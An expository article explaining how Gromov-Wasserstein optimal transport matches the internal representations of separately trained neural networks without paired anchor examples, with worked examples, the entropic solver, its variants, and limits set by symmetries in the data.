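# Matching the internal representations of different neural networks without anchor examples, using Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport

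## What is being matched, and what is an anchor?

Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport is a method for pairing the points of two sets using only the distances within each set, so it can be used when distances between the sets can't be measured. Machine learning researchers use it to match the internal representations of neural networks. Two networks trained separately represent information about the same things in different internal coordinates, and a researcher may want to find what in one corresponds to what in the other without knowing any matching pairs in advance. If this worked reliably, researchers could carry over a label for a component of one model to the next model, and two hospitals could compare models without pooling their patients' records.

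A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers at each of its layers. The list at a chosen layer is the network's *representation* of that input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) defines a representation as a function $f$ that assigns to each input $x$ a vector $f(x)$ in $\mathbb{R}^n$. If $n$ is 768, each sentence becomes a point in 768-dimensional space. A thousand sentences become a *point cloud*, a finite set of vectors in one model's space.

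### Why the coordinates disagree

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose a layer computes $z=\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and the next layer multiplies $z$ by weights $W_2$. If we shuffle the neurons with a permutation matrix $P$, replacing $W_1$ by $PW_1$, $b_1$ by $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$, the two shuffles cancel and the network gives the same output for every input. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such rearrangements for a small network with three layers of 512 neurons, and observe that only the random seed determines which of them training reaches. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if the initial weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is exactly as likely to end at any shuffled copy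 of a network as at the network itself.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have more freedom than this. Their layers read from and add to one running vector, the residual stream. Many of them rescale that vector with RMSNorm, which divides it by its root-mean-square size. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that one can then rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights without changing the function the model computes. But RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that a general rotation works only after one folds those gains into neighbouring weights. With the gains left in place, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of each independently, which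 still gives $2^d\,d!$ possibilities in $d$ dimensions. Coordinate 17 in one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function, so one can't say which neuron is which until somebody fixes the coordinates.

Shuffles, sign flips and rotations are all *isometries*, maps that leave every distance unchanged, so they don't affect a method that uses only distances. But networks trained from different random seeds also differ in what they learned, and the algebra above doesn't limit by how much. Experiments suggest that the distances can still be similar. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained one autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it) several times from scratch on images of handwritten digits. The narrow layer had just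 two numbers, so the whole space could be plotted on a page. Each run put the digits in different places, but the distances between them were approximately the same.

Huh and colleagues make a much bolder claim, which they call the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They describe each network by its kernel, the table of inner products $\langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$ for all pairs of inputs. In these terms, the hypothesis is that models come to share one pattern of similarities between inputs as they become larger and more capable. This could be true even if no neuron in one model had a counterpart in another.

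### A point can stand for an input or for a feature

The activations of $p$ neurons on $n$ inputs form a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row is the representation of one input, and matching rows means pairing representations across models, such as the vector for "dog" in model A with the vector for "dog" in model B. Each column is the behaviour of one neuron across all the inputs, and matching columns means finding the neuron in B that has the same function as a given neuron in A.

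A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute internally, often study something else. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an additional network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*, with a direction in the model's space and an activation on each input. One latent might be active on Arabic text, another on the names of bridges. Neurons and latents both count as features. The directions in an SAE's dictionary are expressed in its model's coordinates, so, as Sweeney points out, relabelling the coordinates changes the directions to match.

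Matching the inputs of two models correctly does not guarantee that their features can be matched. Suppose model A has two neurons and represents "dog" as $(1, 0)$ and "car" as $(0, 1)$, so that it has a dog neuron and a car neuron. Model B is model A rotated by 45 degrees, which puts "dog" at $(0.71, 0.71)$ and "car" at $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The distance between the two words is $\sqrt{2}$ in both models, so their similarity tables are identical. But B's first neuron takes opposite values for the two words, and its second responds equally to both. A's dog neuron therefore has no counterpart in B, even if every input is matched correctly.

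Trained networks may show something like this. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starts. They used a similarity score over inputs to match each layer of one copy to the corresponding layer of another, and found the right layer 99.3% of the time. They also cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2018), who looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activity, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers. The two findings are compatible because a rotation doesn't change the score over inputs but can mix the activity of all the neurons.

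The two problems are connected when both networks have seen the same known inputs. One can then correlate the activations of every neuron in A with those of every neuron in B and pick the best one-to-one assignment, which Ainsworth and colleagues do with a fast, standard algorithm. A best assignment always exists, so one still has to check whether the paired neurons do the same job.

### Anchors, and samples without them

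An *anchor* is an example for which we have a vector from each model and know that the two vectors correspond. The sentence "the dog barked" is an anchor if we run it through both A and B and keep the two vectors paired. The inputs need not be identical. Moschella and colleagues use the term "parallel anchors" for paired inputs from different domains, such as corresponding Amazon reviews in two languages.

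*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two situations without anchors. With *permuted samples*, both models have encoded the same inputs, say a thousand photographs, but somebody has removed the file names and shuffled the vectors. Every vector from A has exactly one true partner among the vectors from B, and only the order is missing. With *independent samples*, A has encoded a thousand photographs and B a thousand others from the same collection, so the true partner of a vector from A is almost surely not in B's set. One can still hope to recover a rule that takes any point in A's space to the place where B would have put the same photograph. Syrota and colleagues call this rule the alignment map. Real cases can fall in between, with some photographs in common. Permuted samples are the easier problem because, if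 the two models share their distances, their distance tables are identical up to reordering, whereas the tables from two independent samples never agree exactly.

Matching is much easier with anchors. Let the rows of a matrix $R_A$ be the anchors' vectors from A, and let the rows of $R_B$ be their vectors from B, in the same order. The *Procrustes map* is the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimises the summed squared error $\|R_A - R_BO\|_F^2$. It can be computed in closed form from a singular value decomposition of $R_B^\top R_A$, as Theus and colleagues do for weights. *CKA*, or centred kernel alignment, is the score that Kornblith and colleagues used on their layers, and it doesn't provide a map. For activations $X$ and $Y$ of the same inputs, with every column centred, linear CKA is $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 / (\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$, which equals 1 when the two tables of similarities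 between inputs are proportional. *Relative representations*, proposed by Moschella and colleagues, replace each vector with the list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. Rotating a space doesn't change these cosines, so lists from different models are directly comparable. Using 300 anchor words, they compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words. Their ranking score, which is 1 if the top match for every word in the other model is the same word, rose from 0.00 on the raw vectors to 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. All of these calculations require the rows of the two models to correspond, so they fail if one model's rows are shuffled.

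### When there are no anchors

A researcher who can run two language models can easily get anchors by feeding both the same text. Matching without anchors is therefore useful only when this is impossible or would assume the correspondence that the matching is meant to find.

Two networks that take different kinds of data can't be given the same input. A vision model takes images, for example, and a language model takes text. Huh and colleagues worked around this by using images from Wikipedia and their captions, treating an image and its caption as the same item. Their measurements of agreement between vision and language therefore start from known pairs, and do not show that anyone could have found those pairs without being given them. Many kinds of data have no equivalent of captions. For example, if two laboratories measure gene activity in different cells of the same tissue, they have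 no cell in common to use as a known pair.

Anchors may also be unavailable for privacy reasons. Syrota and colleagues mention models separated by data-privacy restrictions, and audits of proprietary vector databases, where search services store representations of their documents. An auditor who wants to know how much a leaked database reveals has the vectors but not the texts.

Sometimes a developer publishes part of a model and no data. Published weights are the easier case, because anybody with both sets of weights can usually run both models and make anchors. Ainsworth and colleagues can even match neurons from weights alone when the architectures are the same. Their method relies on the first layers of both networks reading the same pixels in the same order, which largely serves as an anchor. An SAE dictionary published without its model is a list of directions in a space that only the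 developer can access, so it provides no similar starting point for matching.

Finally, a study may aim to test the correspondence itself. Comparisons with known labels assume that "red" in one set of similarity judgements corresponds to "red" in the other. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, which introduces a software toolbox for Gromov-Wasserstein matching, mentions the case where the research goal is to test this assumption. Kawakita and colleagues did so in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They collected ratings of how similar 93 colours look, from people and from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used the colour labels only to score the matching afterwards. They consider a correlation computed with known labels too weak a test, citing earlier work in which it reached 0.95 although only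 broad categories corresponded, not individual items. In such a study anchors exist, but the researchers choose not to use them for matching. The samples are permuted, because both sides judged the same 93 colours.

### Ordinary optimal transport and the missing cost

Optimal transport is the classical theory of moving goods at the least total cost. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), by Gabriel Peyré and Marco Cuturi, illustrates it with warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds an amount $a_i$, factory $j$ needs an amount $b_j$, and moving one unit from $i$ to $j$ costs $C_{ij}$. A *coupling*, or transport plan, is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. Its rows must add up to the stocks and its columns to the needs, and the best coupling minimises $\sum_{ij} C_{ij}P_{ij}$. Here is a small case with its solution:

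| | Factory 1 (needs 0.5) | Factory 2 (needs 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse 1 (holds 0.6) | cost 1, send 0.5 | cost 3, send 0.1 |
| Warehouse 2 (holds 0.4) | cost 2, send 0 | cost 1, send 0.4 |

The total is $0.5 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2$. The worst plan, which sends all of warehouse 2's stock to factory 1, has a total of 2.4. Warehouse 1 has to split its stock. A coupling allows such splits, so it is more flexible than a list of pairs and can match two sides with different numbers of points and unequal weights. When both sides have $n$ points of weight $1/n$, a one-to-one matching is a coupling with a single non-zero entry in each row and column.

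To match representations with ordinary transport, one would treat A's points as the warehouses and B's points as the factories. The weights are easy to choose, but the costs are not, because $C_{ij}$ would have to measure the distance between a vector in A's space and a vector in B's. If A has 768 dimensions and B has 4,096, one cannot even subtract the vectors. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, 2026) identifies this as the limit of ordinary transport, which requires a cost function, because there is no natural one between spaces of fundamentally different objects.

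Equal dimensions are arguably worse, because we can then subtract the vectors but the result means nothing. Let A represent "dog" as $(1, 0)$ and "cat" as $(0, 2)$, and let B be the same network with its two neurons swapped, so that "dog" is $(0, 1)$ and "cat" is $(2, 0)$. Suppose the cost is squared distance and each word has weight one half. Pairing dog with dog and cat with cat has cost $\tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 8 = 5$. Pairing dog with cat and cat with dog has cost $\tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 = 1$, so ordinary transport returns the wrong matching. The swap doesn't change the distance between "dog" and "cat", which is $\sqrt5$ in both models. Gromov-Wasserstein transport keeps the weights and the coupling table, but scores a coupling by how well these within-model distances agree.

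## How does Gromov-Wasserstein find a correspondence?

Suppose model A has represented $n$ items and model B has represented $m$. Let $D^A_{ik}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $k$ in A's space, and let $D^B_{jl}$ be the distance between items $j$ and $l$ in B's space. Each item has a weight, $\mu_i$ in A and $\nu_j$ in B, usually $1/n$ and $1/m$. As before, the rows of a coupling $P$ add up to the $\mu_i$ and its columns to the $\nu_j$. The Gromov-Wasserstein cost of $P$ is

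$$E(P)=\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\left(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl}\right)^2P_{ij}\,P_{kl},$$

where $i$ and $k$ run over A's items and $j$ and $l$ over B's. The Gromov-Wasserstein problem is to find the coupling with the lowest cost.

The sum compares pairs of items in A with pairs in B. The product $P_{ij}P_{kl}$ is large only if the coupling sends $i$ to $j$ and $k$ to $l$. The distance between $i$ and $k$ should then equal the distance between $j$ and $l$, and the squared difference penalizes any mismatch. No term contains a distance from A's space to B's, so the method doesn't need the cross-space cost that ordinary transport requires. The terms with $i=k$ penalize splitting an item. If half of item $i$ goes to $j$ and half to $l$, the sum compares $D^A_{ii}=0$ with $D^B_{jl}$, which increases the sum unless $j$ and $l$ lie in the same place.

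### A triangle matched to itself

Suppose models A and B each have three points of weight $1/3$. In A, the distances are 3 between $a_1$ and $a_2$, 4 between $a_1$ and $a_3$, and 5 between $a_2$ and $a_3$. In B, they are 4 between $b_1$ and $b_2$, 5 between $b_1$ and $b_3$, and 3 between $b_2$ and $b_3$. Both sets of points form the same 3-4-5 triangle, with the corners numbered differently. The table compares the matching $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_3$, $a_3$–$b_1$ with the naive matching, which pairs points that have the same number.

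| Pair in A | Distance | Partners in the first matching | Distance | Partners by number | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1,a_2$ | 3 | $b_2,b_3$ | 3 | $b_1,b_2$ | 4 |
| $a_1,a_3$ | 4 | $b_2,b_1$ | 4 | $b_1,b_3$ | 5 |
| $a_2,a_3$ | 5 | $b_3,b_1$ | 5 | $b_2,b_3$ | 3 |

In the first matching every distance agrees, so the cost is 0. Matching by number gives squared differences of 1, 1 and 4. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, once in each order, and each product of weights is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac19$, so the cost is $2(1+1+4)/9=1.33$. The other four one-to-one matchings cost 0.44, 0.44, 1.33 and 1.78.

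The uniform coupling spreads every point of A evenly over B, with all nine entries equal to $1/9$. Its cost is the average of $(x-y)^2$ over all pairs of an entry $x$ from $D^A$ and an entry $y$ from $D^B$. Each matrix contains three zeros and two each of 3, 4 and 5, so the mean entry is $24/9$ and the mean squared entry is $100/9$. The cost is therefore $\tfrac{100}{9}+\tfrac{100}{9}-2\left(\tfrac{24}{9}\right)^2=22.2-14.2=8.0$. In this example, that is much higher than the cost of any one-to-one matching, including the wrong ones.

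### When the cost is zero

Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, developed this cost to compare shapes, such as three-dimensional models of animals in different poses. Mémoli's objects are *metric measure spaces*, that is, sets of points with distances and weights. The central theorem states that the lowest cost is zero exactly when an isometry carries one space onto the other and carries the weights along with it. (Mémoli's own distance includes a root and a factor of one half, so for squared differences it is $\tfrac12\sqrt{\min E}$. The zeros are the same.)

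If such an isometry exists, the coupling that follows it has cost zero. Conversely, suppose a coupling has cost zero. Then any two pairs that carry weight, $(x,y)$ and $(x',y')$, must satisfy $d_A(x,x')=d_B(y,y')$. If $x$ has two partners, $y$ and $y'$, the distance between them must equal the distance from $x$ to itself, which is 0, so they are the same point. The same argument works from B to A, so the coupling pairs the points one to one and preserves all distances. Each $x$ sends all its weight to a single partner, which receives weight from no other point, so paired points have equal weight.

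The condition on weights matters even when the distances are identical. Suppose each model has two points a distance 1 apart, with weights $\tfrac12,\tfrac12$ in A and $\tfrac14,\tfrac34$ in B. Some weight has to split, and the lowest possible cost is 0.375.

If the two clouds lie in Euclidean spaces of the same dimension, a zero-cost matching also yields a map for points outside the sample. The lecture slides *Shape Matching using Gromov-Hausdorff distances* give the folklore lemma that when all pairwise distances agree, some rigid motion takes each point to its partner. After centring both clouds, one can compute this motion as a Procrustes map. The zero-cost matching is not always unique, since a cloud with symmetries has several.

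### Permutations and couplings

When both models have $n$ points of equal weight, a researcher may want a one-to-one matching and nothing else. Let $\pi(i)$ be the partner of point $i$. Then $P_{ij}$ is $1/n$ if $j=\pi(i)$ and 0 otherwise, and the cost becomes

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,k}\left(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}\right)^2.$$

Finding the best $\pi$ is a *quadratic assignment problem*, which is NP-hard in general. It is quadratic because the penalty for one pair depends on which other pairs we choose. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, use this form to match image classes with their text descriptions, and point out that other similarity scores, including CKA, also fit it. If we expand the square, the only part that depends on $\pi$ is $-2\sum_{i,k}D^A_{ik}D^B_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}$. With centred inner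 products in place of distances, that sum is the numerator of linear CKA, and shuffling doesn't change the denominator, so solving this version of the problem means finding the shuffle with the highest CKA.

With $n$ equally weighted points on each side and the usual choices of matrix, no coupling that spreads a point's weight over several others can beat the best permutation. *Averaged Mirror Descent and Dual Gradient Methods* (Marks, Rioux and Passeggeri, 2026) explains why for costs of *conditionally negative type*, which equal squared distances once the points are placed in a suitable, possibly infinite-dimensional, space. For these costs $E(P)$ is a constant plus a linear term minus a sum of squares, so it is concave. A concave function on a region with flat faces takes its lowest value at a corner, and the corners of the set of couplings are exactly the permutations. Couplings are still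 useful because they allow $n\neq m$ and vary continuously, which lets an algorithm improve them in small steps.

### What to put in the matrices

The formula for $E$ does not require $D^A$ and $D^B$ to contain distances. *Uncovering Challenges of Solving the Continuous Gromov-Wasserstein Problem* (Aramayo-Carrasco, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2023) mentions cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and inner products as options. The choice determines which differences between two models affect $E$.

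Neither Euclidean distances nor their squares change when the whole cloud is rotated, reflected or shifted. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) show in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* that the zero-cost theorem still holds for squared distances, although they violate the triangle inequality. But squaring changes which imperfect matchings are preferred, because it penalises the same difference more at longer distances. If one model has a distance of 1 where the other has 2, the squared distances differ by 3 and the penalty is 9. If the distances are 10 and 11, the squares differ by 21 and the penalty is 441. With plain distances, both penalties would be 1. Houry and colleagues accordingly find that squared distances favour long-range structure and are sensitive to outliers.

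Inner products depend on where the origin is. Adding the same vector to every representation in B doesn't change the distances within B but does change the inner products, so two clouds that match by distance may not match by inner product. Agreement in inner products is stricter, because they determine the distances through $\|x-x'\|^2=\langle x,x\rangle+\langle x',x'\rangle-2\langle x,x'\rangle$. Centring each cloud first removes the dependence on a common shift. Cosines also depend on the origin, and they discard length, so a vector and its double become the same point. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Matching by cosine is therefore the same as rescaling every vector to length 1 and matching by squared distance, up to a factor of 4 in the objective.

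Cosines don't depend on the lengths of the vectors, but distances, squared distances and inner products do, and these lengths differ between models of different width. Before applying its learned gains, RMSNorm scales every vector in $n$ dimensions to a length of $\sqrt n$, which is 27.7 for a model with 768 dimensions and 64 for one with 4,096. If the two clouds have the same shape, all distances in the wider model are 2.3 times as large, and all squared distances and inner products are 5.3 times as large.

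A high cost may mean only that one model's distances are larger overall. If we double all the distances in B's triangle, the correct matching has a cost of $2(3^2+4^2+5^2)/9=11.1$, which is more than the uniform coupling's cost before the doubling. No coupling has a lower cost, because a lower bound of Mémoli's implies that $E$ is at least the squared difference between the root-mean-square distances of the two clouds, here $(6.67-3.33)^2$.

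The scale of the distance matrices doesn't change which coupling is best, provided that the loss is the squared difference and there is no further penalty. Multiplying $D^B$ by $s$ multiplies the only part of the cost that depends on $P$ by $s$, so the minimiser doesn't change. Normalisation becomes necessary once the objective contains a second term, as in the entropic version that most people run, because the effect of the penalty weight $\varepsilon$ depends on the scale of the distances. In the example with widths 768 and 4,096, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 on matrices divided by 27.7 and 64 has the same effect as an $\varepsilon$ of about 18 on the raw ones. Without normalisation, a setting that works for one pair of models would have a different effect on the next.

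The distance matrices can be normalised in several ways. The colour study *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* scales each matrix from 0 to 1. Mémoli divided by the largest distance when comparing clustering trees, so that only their shape mattered. A single outlier can then shrink every other distance in its cloud. Dividing by the mean or root-mean-square distance largely avoids this.

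### The entropic algorithm

*Gromov-Wasserstein Averaging of Kernel and Distance Matrices* (Peyré, Cuturi and Solomon, 2016) introduced the algorithm that most later work uses or modifies. It minimises $E(P)$ plus $\varepsilon$ times a penalty for concentrated couplings. One can write the penalty as $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{\mu_i\nu_j}$, which is zero when every point spreads its mass over all the points on the other side in proportion to their weights. $E$ is difficult to minimise because $P$ occurs in it twice, so the algorithm holds one copy of $P$ fixed and solves for the other, which is an ordinary transport problem.

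1. Choose a starting coupling, commonly the fully spread one, $P_{ij}=\mu_i\nu_j$.
2. Linearise the cost at the current coupling by computing the table $C_{ij}=2\sum_{k,l}(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{jl})^2P_{kl}$. The entry $C_{ij}$ measures how badly the pair $(i,j)$ fits with all the pairs that $P$ currently favours. It plays the part of the missing cost between a point in A and a point in B.
3. Solve the transport problem with cost table $C$ and the entropic penalty. Its solution has the form $P_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* finds the scaling factors by alternating two corrections: it sets $u_i=\mu_i/\sum_jK_{ij}v_j$, which makes the row totals right, and then $v_j=\nu_j/\sum_iK_{ij}u_i$, which makes the column totals right and slightly upsets the rows. Repeating this brings both into line.
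4. Go back to step 2 with the new coupling, and stop when it no longer changes.

(Papers place factors of 2 differently in these formulas, which amounts to rescaling $\varepsilon$.)

In the triangle example one can follow the first round by hand. At the uniform coupling, half of each entry of $C$ is

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 8.00 | 5.78 | 7.22 |
| $a_2$ | 9.00 | 7.22 | 8.44 |
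| $a_3$ | 9.33 | 8.00 | 9.00 |

The entries for the correct pairs $a_1$–$b_2$, $a_2$–$b_3$ and $a_3$–$b_1$ add up to 23.56, and those for the next-best matchings to 23.78. The smallest entry in every row is the one for $b_2$, so $a_1$–$b_2$ is the only correct pair with the smallest entry in its row. The correct matching has the lowest sum only because the column totals rule out matching all three points to $b_2$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first round puts about 88% of the weight on the correct pairs. The second round computes $C$ from this much better coupling and puts practically all of the weight on those pairs.

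From a fully spread start, the only part of $C$ that affects the first round is the product of the mean distance from $i$ to A's points and the mean distance from $j$ to B's points. So the algorithm begins by pairing central points with central points and remote points with remote ones. In the triangle, the mean distances are 2.33, 2.67 and 3 in both A and B, which is enough for the first round to identify every corner. In a cloud where many points are about equally central, the mean distances barely distinguish them, and the later rounds start from a vague or misleading matching.

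### What a step costs, and whether the steps settle

Computing the table $C$ directly requires $n^2m^2$ terms, or $10^{12}$ for a thousand points on each side. Peyré and colleagues avoid this by expanding the square. The squared terms depend only on the weights, and the rest is the matrix product $D^APD^B$, so a step takes on the order of $n^2m+nm^2$ operations, or $2\times10^9$ for the same thousand points. Each Sinkhorn correction takes about $nm$ operations.

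That is still cubic in the number of points. Houry and colleagues reduce it to quadratic for costs of conditionally negative type. They replace the distance tables with coordinates, then alternate between finding a linear map that aligns the two spaces and solving an ordinary transport problem under that map. On a laptop, matching two hand shapes of 10,000 points each took 426 seconds with the 2016 algorithm, 21 seconds with their basic solver, and 5 seconds with a version that starts on a coarse subsample. At 25,000 points, the 2016 algorithm ran out of memory. The shapes were surfaces in three dimensions, and they kept only about 20 coordinates per point. The speedup would be smaller for representations that need hundreds.

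Peyré and colleagues could not prove that their loop converges, although it always did in their experiments. The loop amounts to gradient descent with a step size of $1/\varepsilon$, and the theory they cite guarantees convergence only for step sizes below a limit that may be smaller than this. Marks and colleagues reconstruct a case in which the loop doesn't converge, using two clouds of 15 points, the sixth power of the Euclidean distance as the cost, and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The loop ends up alternating between two couplings, whereas with $\varepsilon=0.1$ it converges. They fix this by taking a weighted average of each new coupling and the previous one, and they prove that this converges for arbitrary matrices if the steps are small enough. The step size in the proof is too small to be practical, but in this example moving halfway to the new coupling at each step was enough for convergence,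 while moving nine tenths of the way was not.

The sixth power is an unusual choice. With any of the four standard matrices, $E$ is concave and lies below its linear approximation. A coupling that lowers the approximation plus the penalty therefore lowers the true objective by at least as much. Houry and colleagues prove this steady decrease for costs of conditionally negative type. The loop may still settle in a local minimum, which depends on the starting coupling and on $\varepsilon$.

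### Fused, unbalanced and partial versions

The plain cost ignores everything about a point except its distances to the others. *Fused gromov-wasserstein distance for structured objects* identifies this as a loss of information, because the points often have features of their own that one could compare directly. The *fused* version adds them back:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}P_{ij}+\alpha\,E(P).$$

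Here $M_{ij}$ is the difference between the features of $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, from ordinary transport at $\alpha = 0$ to plain Gromov-Wasserstein at $\alpha = 1$. The features must mean the same thing in both models, which rules out the raw coordinates of two separately trained models. For SAE latents, the feature could be the fraction of inputs on which each latent is active. This would distinguish two latents that have similar distances to the rest but very different activity. The scale of the matrices also matters here because it shifts the balance between the terms.

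The row and column totals cause a different problem, because they force every point to be matched even if it has no counterpart. Suppose we add a fourth point $b_4$ to B's triangle, for something that B represents and A doesn't. If each of B's points has a weight of $1/4$, a quarter of A's weight has to go to $b_4$, which distorts the matching of the other three.

The *unbalanced* version replaces the exact totals with a penalty, weighted by $\rho$, on how far the coupling's row and column totals differ from $\mu$ and $\nu$. It can leave $b_4$ mostly unmatched and incur the penalty. As $\rho$ becomes very large, it returns to the plain problem. The *partial* version keeps hard constraints but fixes only the total amount moved, $s<1$, while row $i$ can total at most $\mu_i$ and column $j$ at most $\nu_j$. With $s=3/4$, each correct pair in the triangle can carry $1/4$, $b_4$ receives nothing,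 and the objective is 0 again.

In both versions, matching less can lower the cost. With $s=1/4$, all the weight can go on a single pair, such as $a_1$ with $b_1$. The cost is then zero even if the match is wrong, because there is no second pair with which to compare distances. The right value of $s$ is the share of points that have a true counterpart. For two photograph collections that partly overlap, choosing this value requires knowing the size of the overlap before matching any photographs.

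## When is the true matching the only optimum?

Suppose model A represents three items as points $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The point $a_1$ is 3 away from both $a_2$ and $a_3$, which are 5 apart. Model B has the same triangle, and the true partner of each $a_i$ is $b_i$. The true matching and the matching that swaps the partners of $a_2$ and $a_3$ both have a cost of 0, because $a_2$ and $a_3$ are equally far from $a_1$. The other four one-to-one matchings each have a cost of 1.78. Minimizing the cost therefore identifies the partner of $a_1$ but not the partners of $a_2$ and $a_3$, whereas in the 3-4-5 triangle it identified all three.

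The average of the two perfect matchings splits $a_2$ and $a_3$ evenly between $b_2$ and $b_3$. This splitting raises the cost to 5.56, higher than that of any wrong one-to-one matching. A solver that minimises the plain cost therefore has to return one of the two perfect matchings, and because their costs are equal, it may return the wrong one.

### Why neither a better solver nor more data helps

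A *symmetry*, or automorphism, of a cloud is a rearrangement $\sigma$ of its points that leaves all distances and weights unchanged, such as the exchange of $a_2$ and $a_3$. Take any matching $\pi$, good or bad, and apply $\sigma$ first. The combined matching sends $i$ to $\pi(\sigma(i))$, and its cost is

$$E(\pi\circ\sigma)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,k}\left(D^A_{ik}-D^B_{\pi(\sigma(i))\,\pi(\sigma(k))}\right)^2.$$

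Since $\sigma$ is a symmetry, we can replace $D^A_{ik}$ by $D^A_{\sigma(i)\sigma(k)}$. As $i$ and $k$ run over all the points, so do $\sigma(i)$ and $\sigma(k)$. The sum therefore has the same terms as $E(\pi)$ in a different order, so $E(\pi\circ\sigma)=E(\pi)$.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, use this result to argue that some matching experiments are bound to fail even before anyone collects data. The proof assumes nothing about B, so even if B's distances are noisy, each symmetry of A turns any matching into one with the same objective value. A better solver finds a minimum more reliably, but it doesn't show which minimum is the true matching. More data helps only if the new points break the symmetry. In the triangle, adding any number of points that are equally far from $a_2$ and $a_3$ leaves the tie in place.

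Houry and colleagues prove that the entropically penalised objective has a single minimiser when $\varepsilon$ is large enough, but this minimiser doesn't resolve the ambiguity caused by symmetry. A symmetry maps every minimiser to a minimiser, so it must leave a unique one unchanged. In the triangle, $a_2$ therefore sends equal weight to $b_2$ and $b_3$. In Houry and colleagues' example, the distributions have full rotational symmetry, and the only coupling that this symmetry leaves unchanged is the fully spread one, which contains no information about which points match.

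Symmetry does not matter if the question is only whether two point clouds have the same shape. *Discrete Gromov–Wasserstein Duality* (Rioux, Marks and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for this that requires the minimum value of the Gromov–Wasserstein objective but not the matching that attains it.

### When the data determine the alignment

With independent samples, the two clouds share no points, so the relevant symmetry is that of the input distribution. Syrota and colleagues work out, under two hypotheses, when that distribution determines the alignment map.

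Under their *metric manifold hypothesis*, inputs lie near a smooth surface that is bounded and in one piece. The surface may have many dimensions, but fewer than the raw data. The density of the data on it is smooth and nowhere zero, and noise is small enough that each input's nearest point on the surface is the one it came from. This is a substantial assumption, because a collection of cat and lorry photographs may well form two separate pieces.

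Their *model coordinates* hypothesis requires that each model give every point on the surface its own vector and that the correspondence be smooth in both directions. A classifier that maps all dogs to one vector violates this.

Let $f_A$ take a vector in A's space to the point on the data surface that it represents, and let $f_B$ do the same for B. The alignment map is then $T=f_B^{-1}\circ f_A$, which goes from A's space to the data and then to B's space. Syrota and colleagues define the distance between two vectors as the length of the shortest path along the surface between the data points they represent. Both models share these distances by construction, so the theorem doesn't establish whether their Euclidean distances agree.

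By the theorem, the maps from A's space to B's that preserve both the distances and the distribution are exactly $f_B^{-1}\circ S\circ f_A$, where $S$ is a symmetry of the data, that is, a map of the surface to itself that preserves distances and density. The identity map is always a symmetry, and it gives $T$. Any other symmetry gives a wrong map that fits just as well. The Gromov-Wasserstein problem therefore has a single optimum, and the alignment is identifiable, if and only if the data distribution has no symmetry other than the identity. Under the two hypotheses, this doesn't depend on the models' architectures or training.

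Syrota and colleagues illustrate this with three distributions on an ordinary sphere. Model A represents each data point as it is, model B rotates every point by 60 degrees, and each model receives its own sample of 2,000 points. The researchers then try to recover the rotation with a simplified, convex version of the matching problem that pairs points with similar distributions of distances.

| Distribution | Symmetries | Error in the rotation |
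|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the sphere | All rotations and reflections | Large |
| Concentrated around one point | Rotations about the axis through that point, and reflections in planes containing the axis | Large |
| Three concentrations of different size and sharpness | Only doing nothing | Under 5° |

Matching more of the 2,000 points didn't reduce the error for the two symmetric distributions.

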